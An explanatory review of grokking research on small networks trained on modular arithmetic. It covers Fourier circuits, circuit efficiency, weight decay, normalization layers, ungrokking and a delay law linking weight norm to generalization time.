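# How normalization and weight decay affect whether neural networks memorize or generalize

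## Grokking, circuits and the kinds of normalization

Training a neural network adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until its answers match those in the training data. The resulting network may have stored the training answers individually, in which case it fails on anything new, or it may compute its answers by a rule that also holds outside the training data. Both kinds of network score perfectly on the training examples, so which one emerges must depend partly on other things, such as the training procedure and the architecture (the fixed plan of the network's layers). The question is whether a designer can choose these so that the network learns the rule, and in particular whether it helps to limit the size of the weights, of the vectors the network computes along the way, or of its final scores.

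Most of the controlled evidence comes from very small networks trained on arithmetic. Arithmetic is useful because the experimenter knows the rule, can list every possible question, and can test the network on every question left out of training.

### The grokking curve

The standard task is addition modulo a prime, often 113. The inputs are two numbers from 0 to 112, and the answer is their ordinary sum, minus 113 if that sum is 113 or more, so 50 + 80 gives 17. Experimenters typically train on a random 30% or so of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs, about 3,830, and keep the other 8,939 for testing. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol that doesn't indicate its size or order, and has to predict the answers for the test pairs.

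Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, first reported that on tasks of this kind a network can generalize long after it has fitted its training data. This is called grokking, and the grokking delay is the number of training steps between the two events, a step being one adjustment of all the weights. Their most extreme example used division modulo 97, with half the pairs in the training set. Accuracy on the training pairs came close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps, so at step 10,000 the network would have seemed only to have memorized them. Accuracy on the held-out pairs barely moved for the first 100,000 steps, then climbed, and took close to a million steps to catch up.

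The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. Power and colleagues tested this on a harder task, composing permutations of five objects. When the training share was around 25–30%, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40–50%, while the time to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With larger training sets, training and validation accuracy tended to rise together.

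Power and colleagues also found that weight decay, a training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, more than halved the data needed to generalize compared with most other interventions they tried. They left it out of their million-step run to show how late generalization could begin. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reported that their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularization (any device that discourages overfitting). Both reports can be right because the set-ups differed. Nanda and colleagues computed each step from the whole training set and ran their main experiment for 40,000 steps, whereas Power and colleagues trained far longer and normally used random batches, which add noise that they found helped generalization.

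### Memorizing and generalizing circuits

A circuit is an internal mechanism by which a network produces its output. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) distinguish memorizing circuits, which produce correct training answers by storing individual examples, from generalizing circuits, which compute answers by a rule that also holds for unseen examples. A network can contain both at once, in any proportion, and their outputs add up. Varma and colleagues explain the late switch from memorizing to generalizing by circuit efficiency, meaning how large an output a circuit produces for a given total size of weights.

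Nanda and colleagues worked out in detail how the generalizing circuit computes modular addition in a one-layer transformer, a small network of the kind behind current language models. They found that the network places the numbers on circles. With 113 equally spaced points on a circle, each unit is a turn of 360/113, or about 3.19 degrees, so 50 sits at 159.3 degrees and 80 at 254.9 degrees. The two turns add up to 414.2 degrees, which is one full circle plus 54.2 degrees, the position of 17, because going around the full circle is equivalent to subtracting 113.

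The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine. Write w = 2πk/113, where the whole number k is the frequency, the number of times the circle goes round as the input runs from 0 to 113. (In the example k = 1.) For inputs a and b the Fourier circuit then works as follows:

1. The embedding, a table that turns each input symbol into a vector, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The middle layers multiply and combine these into cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
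3. The output weights give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). This equals cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

A single low frequency would separate the candidates poorly. With k = 1, the wrong answer 18 is only 3.19 degrees from the right answer, 17, and scores 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed added up the results from five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If we weight them equally for simplicity, the total at the right answer is 5, because all five cosines equal 1. At 18 the cosines are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, which total about −2. When Nanda and colleagues deleted any one of the five frequencies from the network's scores, its predictions became markedly worse, and when they deleted everything except the five, its predictions improved.

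Applying the same deletions at successive points in training shows when the circuit forms. For roughly the first 1,400 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set, here a single step), the network only memorized. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the Fourier circuit formed, but performance on the held-out pairs stayed poor. Test performance jumped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the memorizing components faded. The sudden rise in the grokking curve therefore comes well after the network has begun to compute by the rule.

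Networks learn different versions of this circuit. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes Zhong and colleagues' distinction between "clock" circuits, which add angles as above, and "pizza" circuits, which add the coordinates of the two points. The length of the pizza sum varies with the difference between a and b, so in that version a vector's length carries information as well as its direction. The same idea works for multiplication. Modulo a prime, every non-zero number is a power of one fixed base, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For example, modulo 7 with base 3, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, and their product is 3⁵, which is 5. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that transformers learn modular multiplication this way. Earlier analyses missed this because they looked for frequencies in the numbers rather than in the exponents.

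### Logits, loss and weight decay

Size enters a transformer in several places. Each input symbol starts as a vector, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the input, and MLP layers, which are small networks in their own right, process each position separately. At the end a last weight matrix, the unembedding, turns the final hidden vector h into logits, the scores for each possible answer. The unembedding holds one row of weights, u, for each answer c, and

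logit(c) = ‖u‖ · ‖h‖ · cos θ,

where the double bars denote length and θ is the angle between u and h. A logit can therefore grow because the weights grow, because the hidden vector grows, or because the two point more nearly the same way.

The usual training objective is the cross-entropy loss. For one example it is

loss = −log( exp(logit of the correct answer) / sum of exp(logit) over all answers ),

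and training minimizes its average over the training set. The fraction inside the logarithm is the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. Suppose there are three possible answers and the correct one has logit 2 while the others have 0. The network gives the correct answer a probability of 79%, and the loss is 0.24. Doubling all the logits leaves the ranking untouched but raises the probability to 96% and cuts the loss to 0.04. A network that already answers every training question correctly can thus go on lowering its loss simply by enlarging its logits, and in an ordinary network it does so by enlarging its weights.

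Weight decay pushes the other way. The weight norm, the square root of the sum of squared weights, measures the overall size of the weights, and Varma and colleagues write weight decay as a penalty that adds a multiple of half the squared norm to the loss. Most grokking experiments use something slightly different, an optimizer called AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, introduced. Its parent, Adam, divides the step for each weight by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients (the gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes). If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's pull too, and weights with large gradients shrink less than they should. AdamW keeps the two apart. It takes Adam's step on the cross-entropy alone and separately shrinks every weight by the same fraction:

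new weight = (1 − ηλ) · old weight − η · (Adam's step),

where η is the learning rate and λ the decay coefficient. That is the convention in the software library PyTorch, as *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) sets out. Loshchilov and Hutter's original formula has 1 − λ in place of 1 − ηλ, under which a decay of 1, the commonest setting in grokking papers, would wipe out the old weights at every step. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the values in Nanda and colleagues' main experiment, each step multiplies the weights by 0.999. A weight that the loss did nothing to maintain would halve in about 700 steps.

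### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Normalization layers act on the vectors that pass through a network and leave the stored weights alone. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, proposed LayerNorm. For a vector x with n coordinates, mean μ and standard deviation σ, it computes

LayerNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · (xᵢ − μ)/σ + bᵢ.

Here g is the gain, a learned multiplier for each coordinate, and b is a learned offset. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, dropped the subtraction of the mean and divided by the root mean square alone:

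RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + xₙ²)/n).

With every gain set to 1 and every offset to 0, LayerNorm maps (1, 2, 3, 6) to about (−1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60), and RMSNorm maps it to about (0.28, 0.57, 0.85, 1.70). The input (10, 20, 30, 60) gives the same outputs because both operations discard the overall scale. Before the gain is applied, every RMSNorm output has length √n, where n is the number of components, so the outputs lie on a sphere. The gain stretches that sphere into an ellipsoid, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves. Yildirim (2026) concludes in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* that size remains adjustable in a normalized network, which is true only of the overall scale. Doubling all the gains doubles every output, but the gains are the same for all inputs, so they cannot restore the length that normalization removed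 from a particular vector.

How much a normalization layer constrains also depends on where it sits. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, compared two placements. With x for the residual stream, F for an attention or MLP layer and LN for the normalization, they are

Post-LN: x ← LN(x + F(x))

Pre-LN: x ← x + F(LN(x)), with one more LN just before the unembedding.

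The original transformer used Post-LN, which normalizes the stream after every addition. Pre-LN instead gives each layer a normalized copy and leaves the stream itself unnormalized, so the stream can keep growing. Xiong and colleagues showed that Pre-LN has better-behaved gradients at the start of training and can train without the gradual increase in learning rate that Post-LN needs. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) describes Pre-LN as the modern standard for large language models. A drawback, according to *SiameseNorm* (2026), is that as the stream grows, each later layer changes it relatively less.

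Nanda and colleagues found the Fourier circuit in a transformer without LayerNorm, so weight decay may not have the same effect in a network with normalization as it did there.

### Four interventions on size

Writers often speak of "constraining the norm" as if it were a single measure. At least four different measures go by that description.

| Intervention | Typical form | What it controls | What it leaves free |
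|---|---|---|---|
| Penalizing weights | Weight decay | The weight norm, through a constant pull toward zero | The value at which the norm settles; the lengths of hidden vectors; the logits |
| Normalizing activations | LayerNorm, RMSNorm | The size of a hidden vector at one point in the network | The weight norm; the gain; under Pre-LN, the residual stream |
| Fixing the length of weights | Rescaling chosen weight vectors to length 1 | The length of those vectors | Their directions; the lengths of hidden vectors; all other weights |
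| Bounding logits | A cap on the final scores | The largest possible logit | The sizes of the weights and hidden vectors behind it |

Weight decay has no target norm, so the norm settles where the pull toward zero balances the push from the loss. Experimenters who want a specific norm have to impose it, as *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) did by holding the whole network's norm at a chosen level throughout training. In a network without normalization, smaller weights produce smaller logits. For example, shrinking every weight by 10% in a three-layer ReLU network without biases shrinks the output by 27%. Normalization can break this link. Zhang and Sennrich show that if RMSNorm directly follows a weight matrix, multiplying the matrix by a positive constant leaves the output unchanged. Weight decay still shrinks such a matrix, but this no longer makes the network's answers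 less confident.

Fixing the length of weights does not by itself stop logits from growing either. If every row u of the unembedding has length 1, the formula above reduces to ‖h‖ · cos θ, and the network can still raise its confidence by lengthening h. *nGPT* (2024), a transformer design from Nvidia, prevents this by setting both hidden vectors and weight vectors to length 1, which also makes weight decay unnecessary. It therefore belongs in two rows of the table. More generally, *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) proves that a weight matrix with fixed norm C cannot produce a logit larger than C times the length of its input, so fixed weight norms and normalized inputs together bound the logits without a separate cap.

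A cap can also act on the logits directly. Google's Gemma 2 language model replaces each final logit z with 30 · tanh(z/30), a formula that *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) examines. A raw score of 15 becomes 13.9, a score of 60 becomes 28.9, and no score can exceed 30. Yildirim holds the residual stream and the unembedding rows at length 1 and multiplies their cosines by 10, so every logit lies between −10 and 10. Without the multiplier, the logits would lie between −1 and 1, and with 113 possible answers the probability of the correct one could never exceed about 6%, however well the network had learned the rule.

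A single design often changes several of these things together, so comparing it with an ordinary transformer cannot show which change caused a difference in results. In *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026) tested all sixteen on/off combinations of four components of Yildirim's design: unit-length hidden vectors, unit-length unembedding rows, the multiplier on the logits, and weight decay. None of the networks with unit-length hidden vectors but neither unit-length unembedding rows nor weight decay generalized within 50,000 epochs. Hampton and colleagues point out that their experiment still cannot separate two possible causes of faster generalization. Fixing the length of the hidden vectors also fixes the length of the last one, which feeds the unembedding, so the speedup could come from the geometry inside the network or from the changed scale of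 its logits.

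## Why memorizing costs more weight than generalizing

Weight decay shrinks every weight by the same fraction, whether the weight helps to store answers or to compute them with a general rule. According to Varma and colleagues, it can still favor generalizing, because a circuit that memorizes needs more weight than one that generalizes to produce the same output. A network that has memorized its training set can therefore reduce its total loss (the cross-entropy plus the weight penalty) by strengthening the generalizing circuit and letting the memorizing one shrink.

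### Circuit efficiency

Varma and colleagues compare two circuits by scaling each one until its average logit reaches a standard value. P is the norm of the scaled circuit's weights, and the circuit with the smaller P is more efficient. They prefer P to the ratio of logit to norm because that ratio can change when a circuit is scaled.

They also need the cost of a circuit at other strengths, where strength w means that the circuit's logits are w times the standard ones. In a ReLU network with k layers and no biases, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the outputs by c^k. Reaching strength w therefore takes weights that are w^(1/k) times as large:

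norm at strength w = w^(1/k) · P.

Suppose that k = 2, and that P is 1 for the generalizing circuit and 2 for the memorizing one. At strength 10, their norms are 3.16 and 6.32, and their penalties, which are half the squared norms, are 5 and 20. Both circuits answer the training questions correctly and with equal confidence, so their cross-entropy is the same. Each unit of strength adds 0.5 to the penalty in the generalizing circuit and 2 in the memorizing one. Moving one unit from the memorizing circuit to the generalizing one therefore lowers the penalty by 1.5, so the penalty is lowest when the network has no memorizing circuit.

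With k = 1, the penalty instead grows with the square of the strength, so a generalizing circuit of strength 10 has a penalty of 50 and a memorizing one has a penalty of 200. A mixture with strengths 8 and 2 has a lower penalty than either, 32 + 8 = 40. Varma and colleagues prove that if k is 2 or more, the most efficient circuit ends up with all the strength, and if k is below 2, every circuit keeps a share proportional to P^(−2k/(2−k)). The threshold is 2 because the penalty squares the weights. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2024), Varma predicted from this that if k is small enough, some memorization should survive even with plenty of data, leaving a small gap between training and test performance. He said that such a gap does occur.

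### Three ingredients and a simulation

Efficiency explains which circuit wins in the end but not why it wins late. The full explanation of grokking has three ingredients:

1. There is a generalizing circuit as well as a memorizing one, and both fit the training data.
2. The generalizing circuit is more efficient.
3. The generalizing circuit develops more slowly.

To check that these are sufficient, Varma and colleagues built a simulation out of two fixed lookup tables. Both hold the right answers to the training questions. For the test questions, the generalizing table holds the right answers and the memorizing table holds wrong ones. The network's logits are the sum of the two tables' logits, and gradient descent adjusts only the strength of each table. There are 113 possible answers, k is 1.2, and P is 1 for the generalizing table and 2 for the memorizing one.

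Each strength is the product of two numbers, so that the speed of learning can be controlled separately. The gradient on one factor is proportional to the other factor, so a product of two very small numbers grows slowly at first. In both tables, the first factor starts at 0. The second starts at 1 for the memorizing table and at 0.005 for the generalizing table.

With these settings the simulation reproduces the grokking curve. The memorizing table gains strength quickly, while the generalizing table grows noticeably only around step 2,500. The generalizing table then takes over, and both the test loss and the total norm fall. By the formula above, the split with the smallest total norm at k = 1.2 is 8 to 1 in favour of the generalizing table. When Varma and colleagues raised the generalizing table's P from 1 to 4, making it the less efficient of the two, it never grew and the test loss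 stayed high. When they restored its efficiency but gave both tables the same starting values, the test loss fell together with the training loss, without delay. They didn't need to simulate the absence of the first ingredient, because the test loss can't fall without a generalizing table.

The simulation assumes the difference in speed, and Varma told AXRP that the cause of this difference in real networks is largely unexplained. One possible explanation is that a network can store each answer independently, whereas the parts of a generalizing circuit are useful only together. In the Fourier circuit, for example, output weights tuned to a frequency help little until the earlier layers produce that frequency.

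Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured the speeds of memorizing and generalizing separately. They trained small transformers of many sizes on modular division and on random labels containing the same amount of information, which a network can only memorize. The memorizing time depended on how much of the network's capacity the data filled, and their fitted formula gives about 37 epochs at a tenth of capacity and about 3,100 at half. Small networks, which memorized more slowly than they generalized, generalized without delay even when they had ample capacity to memorize. Consistent grokking began at roughly the size where memorizing became faster than generalizing, although with a systematic offset. These transformers had RMSNorm before every layer and before the unembedding, so this is evidence that the third ingredient also matters in normalized networks, although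 Song and Ye did not measure efficiency.

### The critical dataset size

To explain why learning the rule takes less weight than memorizing, Varma and colleagues consider what happens when the training set grows by one example. On average, the network trained on the larger set cannot use its weight more efficiently than the one trained on the smaller set, because it would then have been the better solution for the smaller set too. If the old network already answers the new example correctly, as one that has learned the rule would, it can stay as it is. Otherwise, fitting the example takes additional weight.

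A generalizing circuit gets new examples right automatically, so its P stays constant as the dataset grows. A memorizing circuit has to change for nearly every new example, so its P rises. Varma and colleagues assume that memorizing is cheaper when there are only a handful of examples. The two costs must then cross at some number of examples, provided the task has enough possible inputs. This is the critical dataset size D_crit:

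P of the memorizing circuit at D_crit = P of the generalizing circuit.

If each memorized example used its own separate weights, with a squared norm of 1, memorizing D examples would take a squared norm of D. A general rule with a squared norm of 1,000 would then be the solution with the smaller squared norm for any dataset of more than 1,000 examples. Real memorizing circuits share weights between examples in ways nobody has worked out, and Varma confirmed to AXRP that the theory does not predict the value of D_crit. The theory does predict that the strength of weight decay won't change D_crit, because the decay coefficient multiplies the penalties on both solutions equally and so cancels out of the comparison. Weaker decay may take longer to produce the result, however.

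Varma and colleagues tested whether memorizing takes more weight than generalizing by training networks that contained only one kind of circuit. They used random labels to produce memorizing networks. To produce generalizing networks, they used large training sets and kept the networks in which the Fourier pattern accounted for more than 95% of the size of the logits. The memorizing networks needed a larger norm to reach a given logit as the dataset grew, while the generalizing networks needed the same norm at every size. However, results varied widely between random seeds, and the most efficient memorizing networks needed a smaller norm than some of the generalizing ones. Random labels may also exaggerate the norm needed to memorize real sums, because they prevent a network from storing a single answer for both 50 + 80 and 80 + 50.

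Training times also support the theory, though only indirectly, because they measure steps rather than weight. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026), So, Lee and No trained small transformers to fill in a 36-entry table that scores the alignment of two short DNA-like strings, and attached four random bits to each answer. The networks took longer to memorize the random bits as the dataset grew, and with large datasets they learned the whole table before the four bits. They learned the rule in the fewest steps at an intermediate dataset size, so having more data than the critical amount doesn't guarantee faster generalization.

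### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If D_crit exists, it should be possible to reverse grokking. A network that has learned the rule and then continues training on fewer than D_crit examples should go back to memorizing, because memorizing takes less weight at that dataset size. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained one-layer transformers on all 12,769 pairs for addition modulo 113, then continued training on subsets of seven sizes between 390 and 1,494 pairs, with ten seeds for each size. On the smallest subsets, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero while training accuracy remained at 100%. Final test accuracy changed sharply with subset size, and the runs that ended near 70% had about 800 to 1,000 pairs, or 6–8% of the total.

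Varying the weight decay as well barely changed the curve of final accuracy against subset size, as predicted. Ungrokking was also common when the experiment was repeated on nine other tasks, and for most of them the strength of weight decay again made no difference to the transition point.

As Varma pointed out on AXRP, some other explanations of grokking don't easily explain this result. One is that networks generalize late because a good representation is hard to find, but here the network already had one. Another is that training moves at random among solutions that fit the data until it reaches the general one, which doesn't explain why a smaller dataset would make the network lose that solution. Ungrokking is a kind of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill as it trains on something new, though here every pair in the subset had been in the original training set.

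Close to D_crit, the two circuits are about equally efficient. If the network settles on a mixture of them, test accuracy should rise late and only partway, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. The theory allows this but doesn't require it, since for k of 2 or more the network would end up using only one circuit. Varma and colleagues trained 200 new networks, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six clearly ended in a semi-grokked state, and a run they show in detail finished at 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at a middling accuracy for a long time before generalizing fully. In one run with 1,532 pairs, test accuracy reached about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100% as the weight norm suddenly dropped. The researchers suspect the network had found a more efficient version of the generalizing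 circuit.

The two experiments give different thresholds. One of the new networks needed about 2,000 pairs to reach 70% accuracy, while networks that had already grokked kept that accuracy with half as many or fewer. If efficiency alone determined the outcome, the starting point wouldn't matter. Varma and colleagues accept that D_crit is an oversimplification, because the initialization and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds. The ungrokking result therefore shows that decay strength hardly affects whether a network keeps a rule it already has, but it doesn't show whether a new network will find the rule.

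In new networks, the strength of decay strongly affects whether they generalize within a limited training time. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) trained small networks without attention under 384 combinations of settings. With a decay of 0.1, fewer than 60% of the runs generalized within 150,000 steps, while nearly all did with a decay of 1.0 or more. Kataria conjectures that the memorizing solution is stable below about 1.0, which would contradict Varma and colleagues. The experiment can't establish this, because weaker decay slows grokking and some of the failed runs may have just needed more time. The semi-grokking runs lasted for tens of millions of epochs. Every run also used at least 30% of the possible pairs, far above the size at which ungrokking occurred. Kataria did find the fall in norm expected from the theory. In 14 runs with a clear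 delay, the norm at generalization was a median of 42% of the norm at memorization.

Too much decay can also prevent learning altogether. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) describes networks with about 12,000 parameters trained on 80% of the pairs in addition modulo 10. The share that grokked was 20% without decay, 27% at 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and zero at 1.0. The collapse at 1.0 is compatible with the theory. The decay coefficient cancels out of a comparison between two circuits, but it still affects whether any circuit is better than none. In the lookup-table model with k = 2, P = 1 and 113 answers, the weight penalty outweighs any gain in confidence once the coefficient reaches about 2, so the best strength is zero.

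### When the general rule is not the cheapest

The theory compares how much weight memorizing and generalizing need, which depends on the architecture. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, give an extreme case. A two-layer network that applies the same input weights to both numbers cannot distinguish 3 + 5 from 5 + 3, so it cannot memorize different labels for the two, however much weight it uses. In networks without this restriction, Liu and Lu replaced up to 80% of the training labels with wrong ones. Test accuracy suffered badly, but it became nearly perfect when they kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron. The remaining frequencies mostly held the wrong labels. The network had to memorize as well as generalize, because the rule cannot reproduce a wrong label, however little weight it needs. With stronger weight decay, networks had to be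 wider to fit the wrong labels, as one would expect if decay penalizes memorizing.

The rule and the memorized labels occupied largely the same neurons, and sorting whole neurons into two groups separated them only partly. But the theory assumes that the memorizing and generalizing circuits have separate weights and interact only through the sum of their logits. Varma called this assumption "completely unrealistic" on the AXRP podcast, but defended it on the grounds that the theory's predictions were accurate.

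Normalization layers would complicate the comparison further. When normalization breaks the link between the size of the weights and the size of the logits, the weight norm no longer measures how much weight a circuit needs to produce logits of a given size. The transformers in Varma and colleagues' experiments almost certainly lacked LayerNorm. Their description of the architecture mentions no normalization, and its dimensions (one layer, a width of 128, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons) match the main network of Nanda and colleagues, which had no LayerNorm.

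Which solution a network reaches also depends on the type of penalty. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) proves that once a network has memorized its data, weight decay approximately leads it toward the zero-loss solution with the smallest norm. But that solution may not generalize. Suppose the true rule has weights (x, y) = (1, 0), and the only training example requires 2x + y = 2. The weights (0.8, 0.4) also fit the example, and their squared norm is 0.8, compared with 1 for the true weights, so weight decay favors the wrong solution. An L1 penalty, which sums the absolute values of the weights, favors the true weights because their sum is 1, compared with 1.2 for the others.

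Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) studied this problem at full scale in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*. When the true solution had few non-zero weights, an L1 penalty recovered it after a delay, but ordinary weight decay alone did not at any initialization scale. L1 also produced grokking on modular addition, even though the L2 norm of the weights increased. Varma and colleagues' theorem covers L1 and similar penalties, so the result fits their theory, provided that "efficient" means efficient under the penalty used.

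Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, present their results as a more direct challenge. They trained networks on addition and subtraction modulo 107 with only 20% of the pairs, and none generalized within 30,000 iterations. Networks that also learned from the output probabilities of another network, which had already grokked the same operation modulo 113, generalized quickly, even without weight decay and while their norm was rising. This shows that generalization doesn't require a falling norm. It is weaker evidence about D_crit, because the grokked network's probabilities carry information about the rule that ordinary labels lack, so the number of pairs no longer measures how much the network has to learn from. Singh and colleagues also put the critical size at 25% of the pairs, but some of Varma and colleagues' networks generalized fully with 12–16% after millions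 of epochs. The 25% figure probably reflects the length of training more than the relative amounts of weight the memorizing and generalizing circuits need.

Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their explanation is that it depends on weight decay, since networks sometimes grok without it. They suggest that gradient descent itself may have a similar but weaker bias toward efficient circuits. But this bias would not obviously explain the result in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), where networks trained without weight decay for around 10 million steps generalized and then stopped generalizing, even though the dataset stayed the same.

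The sharp transition in modular arithmetic depends on there being two distinct groups of circuits, with none in between. One group needs little weight but develops slowly, and the other needs more weight but develops quickly. Larger tasks may lack this separation. Language modelling, for example, draws on many partial skills, such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and Varma and colleagues expect the corresponding circuits to vary widely in speed and efficiency. No single circuit fits all the training data, so there is no shared output at which to compare how much weight each one needs.

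## How weight decay sets the delay, and whether the norm is the cause

Circuit efficiency explains why weight decay favors a general rule over stored answers, but not how many training steps this takes. One way to estimate the delay is to treat it as the time weight decay needs to shrink the weights. Decay removes a known fraction of every weight at each step, so if the network generalizes once its weight norm is low enough, the delay is easy to calculate. It is harder to establish whether a low norm causes generalization or just tends to arrive at the same time.

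### The norm-separation delay law

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, March 2026) proved a version of this argument. A follow-up, *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, May 2026), put it in the form derived here. V is the squared weight norm, η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient.

1. Each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, so it multiplies V by (1 − ηλ)², which is about 1 − 2ηλ. This ignores the gradient of the loss, which is usually small once the network has fitted its training data.
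2. Let V_mem be the value of V when the network reaches 99% accuracy on the training set. After t further steps, V is about V_mem · e^(−2ηλt).
3. Suppose that the network generalizes when V falls to some threshold V*. Setting V equal to V* and solving for t gives a delay of log(V_mem/V*) / (2ηλ), where log is the natural logarithm.
4. Under AdamW, V falls more slowly than this, so the formula needs a measured correction factor κ:

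delay ≈ log(V_mem / V*) / (2κηλ).

With κ = 1, η = 0.001, λ = 1 and a ratio V_mem/V* of 4, the delay is ln(4)/0.002, or about 690 steps. Doubling the decay coefficient would halve it. The initial size of the weights matters much less, because raising the ratio from 4 to 16 only doubles the delay.

For a one-layer transformer trained with AdamW, Truong and colleagues measured a κ of about 0.24, which raises the 690 steps to about 2,900. Adam's rescaling keeps the weight updates fairly large even when the gradients are tiny. If these updates point in random directions, each one adds about η² per weight to the squared norm V, which then levels off near η/(2λ) times the number of weights. For 220,000 weights at the settings above, that is about 110.

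The value of κ depends partly on whether the fit allows for this floor. The 0.24 figure comes from fitting a straight line to log V, as if V would eventually fall to zero. In March, Truong and colleagues had allowed for a floor and found that V approached it at a rate of 0.0014 per step, which corresponds to a κ of about 0.7. That is about 30% slower than weight decay alone, which shrinks the squared norm at 2ηλ, or 0.002 per step. They described it as 41% faster because they compared it with ηλ, or 0.001, which is the rate at which decay shrinks the weights themselves.

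The March theorem covers plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with weight decay, and it gives the delay only up to a constant factor. Its main assumptions are these:

- The network can fit the training data perfectly, and the gradient is zero wherever it does.
- The gradient changes smoothly, at a rate bounded by a constant L, and the learning rate is at most λ/L.
- The noise from random batches averages to zero and has limited variance.
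- The optimizer reaches a memorizing solution with a large norm before decay shrinks the weights.
- As long as V is clearly above its value after grokking, the test loss stays above its final value by at least a fixed amount.

Cross-entropy satisfies the first assumption only approximately, because no finite weights bring it to zero. Without the last assumption, the theorem gives only the time the norm takes to fall. That assumption is also false in general. In a ReLU network without biases or normalization, doubling every weight after the network has learned the rule quadruples V but leaves every answer unchanged. In May, Truong and colleagues treated the link between V* and generalization as something to check by experiment.

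### How well the law predicts delays

The March paper tested the law in 293 runs, most of them on modular addition. All 40 runs with a decay coefficient λ between 0.1 and 1.0 generalized. If the law were exact, the delay times λ, divided by the log of the norm ratio, would be the same at every decay strength. The averages ranged from 434 to 625, so the law held roughly. With λ at 0.01 or below, no run generalized within 15,000 steps. At 2.0, only 3 of 10 runs generalized, and at 5.0 none did, because such strong decay kept the network from reaching a memorizing solution with a large norm.

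Truong and colleagues also varied the modulus. The delay fell from 2,086 steps at modulus 53 to 585 at modulus 127, while the ratio of V at memorization to V after grokking fell from about 29 to 7.5. The law fits these results well, with a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and measured delays. But the training set was always half of all pairs, so it grew more than fivefold over the same range, and the extra data could also have shortened the delay.

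The law fits worst for the learning rate. Reducing η from 0.001 to 0.0001 should make generalization take about ten times as long, but the mean time rose 57-fold, from 1,760 steps to about 100,000. Truong and colleagues suggest that the norm at memorization also changes with the learning rate. But to explain the whole excess, the logarithm of the norm ratio would have to be more than five times as large, which would require a ratio in the hundreds of thousands.

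In a stricter test in the May paper, Truong and colleagues measured κ and V* at one combination of settings, then used the norm at memorization to predict the delays of 26 runs with other learning rates and decay strengths. The delays spanned a 41-fold range, and the average error was 17.7%, about the same as the variation between runs that differed only in random seed. For the smallest modulus, 53, the average error was 67%.

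Kataria found a weaker dependence on weight decay (λ) and learning rate (η). Across the 297 runs that generalized, the total time to generalization was roughly proportional to λ^(−0.64) and η^(−0.50), whereas the law gives an exponent of −1 for each if the norm ratio stays fixed. The comparison is imperfect because total time includes the time to memorize, and the norm ratio varied between runs. The share of the data used for training had a larger effect than either setting, with an exponent of −2.04, so doubling it cut the time to about a quarter.

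Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, compared weight decay with other design choices by training networks on 20% of the pairs in addition modulo 97. In four-layer MLPs trained with SGD, raising the decay coefficient from 0.0001 to 0.001 cut the mean delay from 220,000 steps to about 25,000, close to the tenfold reduction expected if the delay is inversely proportional to the coefficient. At 0.002, the networks did not memorize the training pairs at all. In one-layer transformers trained with AdamW, the delay did not fall steadily as decay increased. With three seeds at each value, the mean delay was about 203,000 steps at a decay of 0.1, 35,000 at 0.5, 65,000 at 2.0 and 24,000 at 5.0.

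Architecture made much less difference. After memorizing, the transformers took an average of 50,800 steps to generalize and the MLPs took 45,600, a ratio of 1.11. Manir and Rupa call these settings matched, but each architecture had its own optimizer, learning rate and decay coefficient. When they chose the best decay coefficient for each architecture, the ratio rose to 1.90, and they treat this as their definitive comparison. This ratio is still uncertain, because it comes from five seeds per architecture and the standard deviation of the transformers' delays was 38,745 steps.

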